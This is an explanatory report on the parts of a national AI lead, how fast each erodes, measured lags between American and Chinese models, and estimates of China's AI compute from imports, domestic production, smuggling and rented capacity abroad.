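# What a national lead in AI consists of, and how fast each part erodes

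## The parts of an AI lead and the ways each can be lost

An AI lead is the advantage that one country's best AI developers hold over another's. It depends on chips and data centers, methods that get more out of each chip, training data, and the researchers who combine these. A country can be ahead in one part and behind in another, and some parts last longer than others. Rivals have reproduced methods within months, while a shortfall in chip production can last for years.

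The United States and China are the main example. *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI's page tracking national positions, puts the two "far ahead of everyone else". They are useful to compare because their strengths differ. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the US leads in chips and model quality, while China produces more energy and trains more top researchers, many of whom then go to work in the US. Since 2022 the US has restricted China's purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment, while methods have spread more freely. Throughout, the lead of firms based in a country counts as that country's lead.

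### What goes into a model

Accounts of an AI lead usually start by dividing it into computing power, algorithms and data. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, explains these three parts through the training of GPT-3, an early text generator. Engineers at OpenAI collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They then designed a program with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and set it to predict the next word of a text. High-performance computers ran for days, adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. The result was a file of numbers, the model's weights, that a computer could use to continue a news report or a poem.

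The chips and data centers determined how many calculations the run could contain, a capacity commonly called compute. Because chips differ, analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's rated performance as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. The data were the filtered writing. Know-how covers the filtering rules, the design of the program, the settings of the run and the code that kept the machines busy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also include techniques that developers apply after the main training run and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to use. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, add the people, arguing that such work relies heavily on expertise that takes a doctorate or years of practice to acquire.

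Most of that expertise goes into work that isn't counted in the cost of a single training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a compute cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, DeepSeek said that this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and outside analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

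Know-how and compute can partly stand in for each other. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the cloud computing bill for GPT-3 at no less than $4.6 million, and report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. They trace such savings to two steps. Money buys operations, at a rate that improves with better hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that improves with better methods. In their notation

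p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent, f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance.

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that factor, so a developer with 1,000 chips and methods twice as efficient matches a rival with 2,000 of the same chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute that language models needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold per year. Developers also increased the compute they put into their largest models about fivefold per year, so effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold per year.

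Because the parts of a lead multiply together, a stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but a great deal to a well-equipped rival who lacks only the recipe.

### Rival goods, tacit skill and upkeep

A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents use by another, and nonrival if any number of parties can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this distinction, and one of his examples applies almost unchanged to AI. A firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a hard disk drive needs a second factory and workforce to double its output, but it can reuse the design. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of that work, describes the contrast as one between objects and ideas.

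Chips are physical objects, so a processor running in Virginia cannot also run in Shenzhen. A training method is an idea. If a follower learns it, the leader still has it, and the follower does not have to repeat the search that found it. Both can also use the same data, because a copied dataset is as good as the original.

An idea's owner may still be able to keep others from using it. Romer treats this power, called excludability, as a separate matter, and it depends on law and technology. Where it is incomplete, there are spillovers, which means one developer produces knowledge and another uses it without paying. AI companies have been trying to reduce spillovers. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023.

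Researchers are hard to classify because they have both skill, which only one country can use at a time, and knowledge of methods, which countries can share. When a researcher leaves the leading country for the follower, the leader loses all of that person's labor, and both countries now have the methods.

Some know-how would stay in the leading country even without secrecy because it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and pass it on in person more readily than through documents. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts that physicists in the 1930s often failed to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, even after reading many papers on it, until a student of its inventor joined them. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q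 of Sapphire* (2001) describes a more recent case in which Western laboratories took some 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case but harder to interpret. The Soviet Union had American bomb plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. But it also had to build a whole nuclear industry in that time, so the four years reflect the work of building factories as well as acquiring skill. The early failures of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, come closer to isolating the effect of skill. Its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down, yet their first two tests fizzled. Dennis concedes, however, that they had chosen novel designs and materials, which would have been risky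 for anyone. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) also concludes that such skill can vanish if no new generation learns it, and that recovering it would then partly mean reinventing it.

Experts disagree about how much AI know-how is tacit. Ahmed and Wahed argued in 2020 that most of it was hard to pass on, because researchers had little understanding of why their networks worked and so had written little of it down as rules. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried that it was too easy to pass on. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Both views can be right if the idea is easy to explain but takes a lot of work to run on thousands of chips, and a full training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code.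 The tacit share also shrinks with time. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

The parts also differ in the upkeep they need. Chips keep working after their owner stops buying more, but they become outdated. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of AI chips' performance per dollar about every two years, so a follower who buys two years later pays about half as much for the same capacity. A lead in know-how needs more frequent renewal. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, methods that are two years old need about eight times the compute of current ones, and a leader who stops discovering better methods soon has little lead left. Researchers need replacing as they retire or leave. Data fall between chips and know-how, since an archive of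 books keeps its value for a long time, but new records of how people use a product arrive only while it has users.

The erosion rate is the share of an advantage lost per year, and the half-life is the time it takes to lose half of it. An advantage with a half-life of two years loses about 29 percent per year, and one with a half-life of eight months loses about 65 percent. A leader that keeps buying chips and discovering methods as fast as the follower may lose nothing, so the halving times for chips and methods are not half-lives of a lead.

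### Leakage, the follower's own progress and obsolescence

A leader can lose an advantage through leakage, when a follower obtains something the leader made, or because the follower builds chips, discovers methods and trains people on its own. An advantage can also become obsolete while the leader still holds it, because something better has replaced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make part of this distinction when they discuss an insight's "shelf life", which ends when a better technique supersedes it or somebody else discovers it independently. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

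Secrecy protects only against leakage. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment slow the follower's own production. A leader can counter obsolescence only by renewing what it has.

Obsolescence through cheaper training does not by itself close a gap. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More developers can now afford that level of accuracy, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because whoever spends the most can now achieve higher performance than before. The leader loses sole possession of the old capability but may be first to a new one. The gap closes only if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve.

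A follower's own progress and leakage are hard to tell apart in practice, and both can contribute to the same model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, which would count as the follower's own progress. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that the gap between American and Chinese models would probably be bigger without distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which would count as leakage.

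The table sets the parts of a lead against the channels through which a follower can obtain them.

| Channel | Chips and data centers | Know-how | Data | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | – | Written methods | Published datasets | – |
| Staff moves | – | Methods and tacit skill | – | The person changes sides |
| Theft | – | Code and documents | Copied datasets | – |
| Model outputs | – | Hints about methods | Answers that serve as training data | – |
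| Sales | Licensed exports | – | Licensed datasets | – |
| Smuggling | Diverted chips | – | – | – |
| Domestic production | The follower's own chips | Independent discovery | The follower's own collection | The follower's own universities |

The table has no row for obsolescence, because nothing changes hands when part of a lead becomes obsolete. It has no column for model weights, because they are the product of all four parts. Someone who steals weights, or downloads them after the developer releases them openly, immediately gets a working system but not the means to build the next one. A stolen method can improve every later model that its new owner trains, though it doesn't provide a working system.

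Chips can leak through only a few channels, though these are not negligible. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Know-how can leak in many more ways, and staff moves are the hardest to stop. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that improvements spread mainly through employees who switched companies, as publication declined. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes leading laboratories that still struggle to keep top researchers even with enormous pay, and likens the field to a single, tightly connected ecosystem. A move between two American firms does nothing directly for China, but it means that more people in more places know each method and could leak it.

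### Ratio, score and lag

Analysts measure a lead in three ways. A resource ratio compares inputs, such as two countries' compute. A score difference compares models on the same tests; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for instance, combines many tests into a single score. A lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader first reaches it.

These can give very different impressions of one situation. Take two invented countries with equally good methods, of which A has eight times the compute of B. Both double their effective compute every three months, which is close to the growth described above. Eight is three doublings, so B stands today where A stood nine months ago. If each doubling adds four points on some test, A's best model scores 12 points higher. An eightfold advantage sounds crushing and a nine-month lag sounds like a close race, yet they describe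 the same two countries. As long as both sides grow at the same steady rate,

lag in years = log(resource ratio) / log(yearly growth factor),

which here is log 8 / log 16, or three quarters of a year.

If progress slows to one doubling per year in both countries, the ratio is still eight and the score difference is still 12 points, but the lag grows to three years. A short lag is therefore poor evidence that two countries have similar resources, and a growing lag does not necessarily mean that the follower has lost ground in chips or skill.

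Which measure matters depends on the use. The lag is how long A alone has a capability, and so how long A has to prepare defenses before B gets it. Pilz and colleagues observe that in direct contests such as financial trading, a small difference in performance can bring most of the reward. When the work requires running many copies of a model at once, the ratio of A's compute to B's matters even if their models are equally good.

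The real figures are similar to the invented ones. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Ostrovsky, also citing Epoch AI, reports that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. The match is loose because the national totals include chips that serve customers and never train a leading model.

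## Measured lags between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average lag using its Capabilities Index (ECI). It arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

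For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. The lag reached its maximum of 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

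The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. Epoch AI has since published scores up to 1 September 2026 for a study of how fast the best models improve. Applying the same rule to those scores gives an average lag of about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7 months. The Chinese company Moonshot passed o3 in January with Kimi K2.5. The release of its Kimi K3 in July cut the lag from seven months to a little over four. No better Chinese model had come out by 1 September, and the lag had grown back to almost six months.

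The lag measured on any one day is sensitive to small changes in scores. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, scored 158.6, just outside the one-point tolerance. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have counted as GPT-5.4 Pro's equal, and the July lag would have been under three months. The 90 percent confidence interval around Kimi K3's score is five points wide. Scores also change between editions of the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the country comparison and 146.5 in September. An average over many months is less sensitive to these variations.

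### Tests by the American and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public: a restricted set of abstract reasoning puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language.

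To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θ_i, task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five fields equal weight. On its final scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then drew a straight trend line through each country's leading models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead.

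In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The six-month lag can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of eight months, because the benchmarks listed for GLM-5.2 no longer included abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest fields, in which it scored 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79 percent.

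Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only in cybersecurity. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and V4 four to seven months behind the frontier. The low end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically trained novice, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

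The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. AISI gives this evidence less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

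*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that, on the same network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but the results suggest that a model four to six months behind on a general index can be further behind in a particular skill.

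### Public, hidden and easy tests

DeepSeek's own figures imply a much shorter lag than CAISI's. They put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

One likely reason is that developers tune their models for tests they can see. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise public scores. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench, a private benchmark, but by only six on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions.

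Whether the tests were hidden or public explains only part of the contrast. Scores on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests are also close to the ceiling, and two models that both score over 90 percent cannot be far apart. GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 about 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that is public but hard. DeepSeek left that benchmark out of its report. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates of the lag therefore reflects the difficulty and selection of tests as well as tuning, and CAISI's results don't separate these effects. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked those that made V4 look bad.

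### Percentages on a compressed scale

Some widely quoted figures make the American lead look tiny. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models trailed by 15 percent early in the year, about 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. The estimate is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

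Percentage differences between scores depend on where a scale starts. On CAISI's scale, V4's score is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the difference would shrink to 20 percent, although each model's chance of solving each task would stay the same. On the ECI, Kimi K3's score of 157.3 is only 3 percent below the highest in the September data, the 162.5 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But American developers had passed Kimi K3's score more than four months before its release.

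Arena's ratings have the same property. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If the leader is rated 1,500, a deficit of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56 percent of the votes. Voters would then have a small but real preference for the leader, though their questions may be much easier than CAISI's tasks.

If LiveBench scores are close to a percentage of correct answers, the leaders also have little room left to improve. V4.1 Flash, which trails the leader by 2.3 points, would then be losing about 14 percent more marks. The gap could have fallen from 15 percent to 3 because Chinese models improved, because American models were approaching the maximum score, or both.

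### Different dates for the same score

Analysts who agree on the scores can still calculate different lags. The table applies four rules to V4, which was released on 24 April 2026 and had a score of 149.2 in Epoch AI's September data.

| Rule for choosing the American date | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the newest record-setting model that V4 outscored | o3-pro, June 2025 | 10.4 months |
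| Release of the first model that outscored V4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Release of the first model that outscored V4 by more than one point | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.5 months |
| Day on which the American trend line reached V4's score | Mid-July 2025 | 9.3 months |

Matching V4 to the American model that scored just below it gives a longer lag than matching it to the one just above, because the best American score rises in jumps. Using the first American model to outscore V4 comes closest to the definition of a lag as the time between two countries reaching the same level. A trend line is less sensitive to release dates but assumes steady progress between releases. The choice of rule alone can change the estimate by almost four months, so CAISI's eight months and the ECI average of seven differ little by comparison.

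The same issue explains an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's work on open-weight models. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by eight ECI points on average. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Yet the study reports an average lag of four months.

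Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for what counts as catching up. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI bootstrapped its results, resampling them many times and recomputing every model's ECI each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model had the higher ECI in at least 5 percent of these samples. A model that is probably worse than the leader can therefore still count as having caught up.

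When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The 5 percent rule therefore shortens the lag by two months, or a little over two points at 14 points a year. The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error. The 90 percent interval for the gap is seven to 11 points, or six to just over nine months, and the best score rises in jumps while the 14-point rate comes from a straight line. The four-month figure is best read as a lag that the data cannot rule out, and six or seven months as the central estimate.

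The open-weight lag can differ from the Chinese lag, because American companies such as Meta have also released open-weight models. In early 2026, however, the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight.

### Models that the public cannot use

All these comparisons measure the lag from models' release dates. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and that a model without enough public benchmark results gets no ECI score. It expects these omissions, along with the weaker private results of open-weight models, to make its estimate of the lag too low.

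The correction depends on how long each side holds its models back:

lag in capability = lag in releases + American delay − Chinese delay,

where a delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If American companies kept their best models for five months and Chinese companies for two, a seven-month lag in releases would be a ten-month lag in capability. If both waited equally long, there would be nothing to correct. Closed developers have more reason to wait, since they can use a model internally or sell it to a few customers, whereas publishing the weights gives it to everyone at once. But Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and Epoch AI gives no figure for either delay.

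An index of public results can understate the American lead by omitting a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has no entry in Epoch AI's September data. CAISI did include Mythos Preview when it tested GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent. A comparison based on GPT-5.5 would have missed almost half of the American lead on that test. Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench and was behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so leaving it out understates the lead mainly in exploiting known flaws.

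### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The lag in general capability has stayed at roughly four to eight months since late 2025, with no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on external data, said the open-weight gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. In November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag might widen to as much as nine months.

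The best evidence that the gap is narrowing is in cybersecurity. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025, and four to seven months for V4 and GLM-5.2. But a lag only describes a level that the follower has already reached. GLM-5.2 took four months to match what American models could do in February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and that four-month lag doesn't predict how long a Chinese model will take to match those two models.

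Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up.

The lag can shrink even when the follower hasn't closed any of the gap in scores. In early May 2024, the best American model was 10.6 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Epoch AI's September data, and the lag was almost 14 months. In late April 2026, the gap was 10.7 points and the lag was about five months. The lag shrank because the best score began to rise faster. It rose by six points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by 14 points a year after them.

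These lags also don't reflect price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 at the developers' advertised prices, but Opus 4.5 is an older and expensive model. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a newer and smaller American model with similar ability to V4, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

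Different causes can also produce the same total lag. If effective compute grows about fifteenfold per year, a developer seven months behind has roughly a fifth of the leader's effective compute. China's developers could have a fifth of the physical compute and equally good methods, or equal compute and methods that are a fifth as efficient. They could also have much less than a fifth of the compute and make up part of the difference with better methods. Distillation can shorten a lag without giving the follower either chips or the ability to make the next advance on its own.

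## Counts of chips and data centers

Chip counts show how large China's compute shortage is. No public register lists who owns the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate the counts from sales, customs records, company accounts and satellite images.

### How analysts count chips

The broadest counts start with what sellers report to investors. Nvidia publishes its revenue from computing products every quarter but rarely the number of chips. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each part by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data amounts to

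H100e = Σ (R × s_k / p_k) × (q_k / q_H100),

where R is revenue, s_k is the share of revenue from model k, p_k is its average price and q_k is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. Prices are a weak point, since an H100 cost anywhere from $22,000 to $35,000 depending on the year and the buyer. As a check, Epoch AI compared its results with a rare disclosure by Nvidia. The model gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.5 million of its successor, Blackwell, up to October 2025. Nvidia said it had shipped four million and three million.

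Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its count of chips from Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, and their estimates differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported selling 117,436 chips that year. Epoch AI subtracts cheap chips for small devices to get about 110,000 data center chips. At 0.26 H100e each, they are equivalent to roughly 29,000 H100e.

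Customs records show where chips arrive, regardless of who owns them. Comparing two countries' records can also reveal smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

Satellite images help analysts count chips in individual data centers. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for finished cooling towers, spinning fans, water vapor and parked cars. They estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, then its computing capacity from that power and the chips it probably uses. This method only works for sites that somebody has found, so the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

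### Why China's share is 5, 10 or 15 percent

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is a little over 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. The figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the share to about 9 percent. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's revenue already includes chips that were later smuggled. This is close to the customs-based estimate of about 10 percent, published in October 2026. That estimate covers compute delivered since 2022, including chips that China makes itself, and probably includes some smuggled servers, since Chinese customs recorded many servers that Malaysia did not. The two figures still differ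 in date, and one is based on who owns the chips while the other is based on where they are.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent of the same world total. More than a million of these are in other countries, where Chinese companies rent them. Without them, China's share is again about 9 percent.

The older figure of 15 percent for China comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which put the US at about 75 percent. Its similarity to ChinaTalk's figure is a coincidence. The paper counted only clusters that researchers could document by early 2025, and such a sample can over- or underrepresent a country. China's share has also fallen since then, at least as measured by ownership.

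The best estimate for the share of chips inside China is 9 or 10 percent. The share available to Chinese developers was closer to 14 percent while they could rent chips freely abroad.

### China's four sources of compute

ChinaTalk's total breaks down as follows.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
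| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute that China's models need and reached nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

**Legal imports.** The first American controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the connections alone, and for a year it sold China the A800 and the H800. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic performance, and Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them. The US extended the controls to both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had high memory bandwidth but only about 15 percent of the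 arithmetic performance of the contemporary H200. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in arithmetic performance to only 224,000 H100s. The US restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports itself.

The H200 followed a similar course. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. A rule in January 2026 limited shipments to China to half the quantity shipped to American customers, required laboratories in the US to test the chips, and was accompanied by a 25 percent tariff. By May the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and worried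 about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

Some H200s reached mainland China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which would be about 94,000 chips at Epoch AI's average Hopper price for 2025. But around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason.

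An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so the chips in Hong Kong alone would have added a third to ChinaTalk's count for mainland China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce before 2028 or 2029. Approved sales are therefore a poor measure of how much compute China received.

**Domestic production.** Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and Alibaba's chip unit is next with about 70,000. Many of these chips were designed in China but relied on foreign components, so part of what counts as domestic production was leakage of those components. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C that found processors from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company,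 and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before controls on it took effect.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up cases from indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

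Epoch AI discounted the cases for such doubts, then scaled them up to about 530,000 H100e by assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It based this rate on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For an estimate from the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a normal year, between about 200 and 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gave about 700,000.

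Combining the two estimates produced the median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either estimate, but some cases feed into both, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. The detection rate matters most. If only a tenth of smuggling were detected, the export-side estimate would be two and a half times as high.

The Malaysian trade gap is a partial check. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as many chips per dollar as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 reflects different assumptions about both which chips smugglers carried and how many.

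**Rented capacity abroad.** American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use chips in other countries over the internet. Data centers in Southeast Asia supplied most of this capacity, including one in Malaysia that Oracle built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use it for large training runs because of long-distance delays. But the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so the distance to the developer should matter little. One reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the larger obstacle.

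On 16 November 2026, the US issued an interim rule against such remote access. Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is $11 billion to $15 billion per quarter, compared with $2.4 billion of direct Hopper sales. The difference suggests that renting had become China's main legal route to American chips. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

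### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

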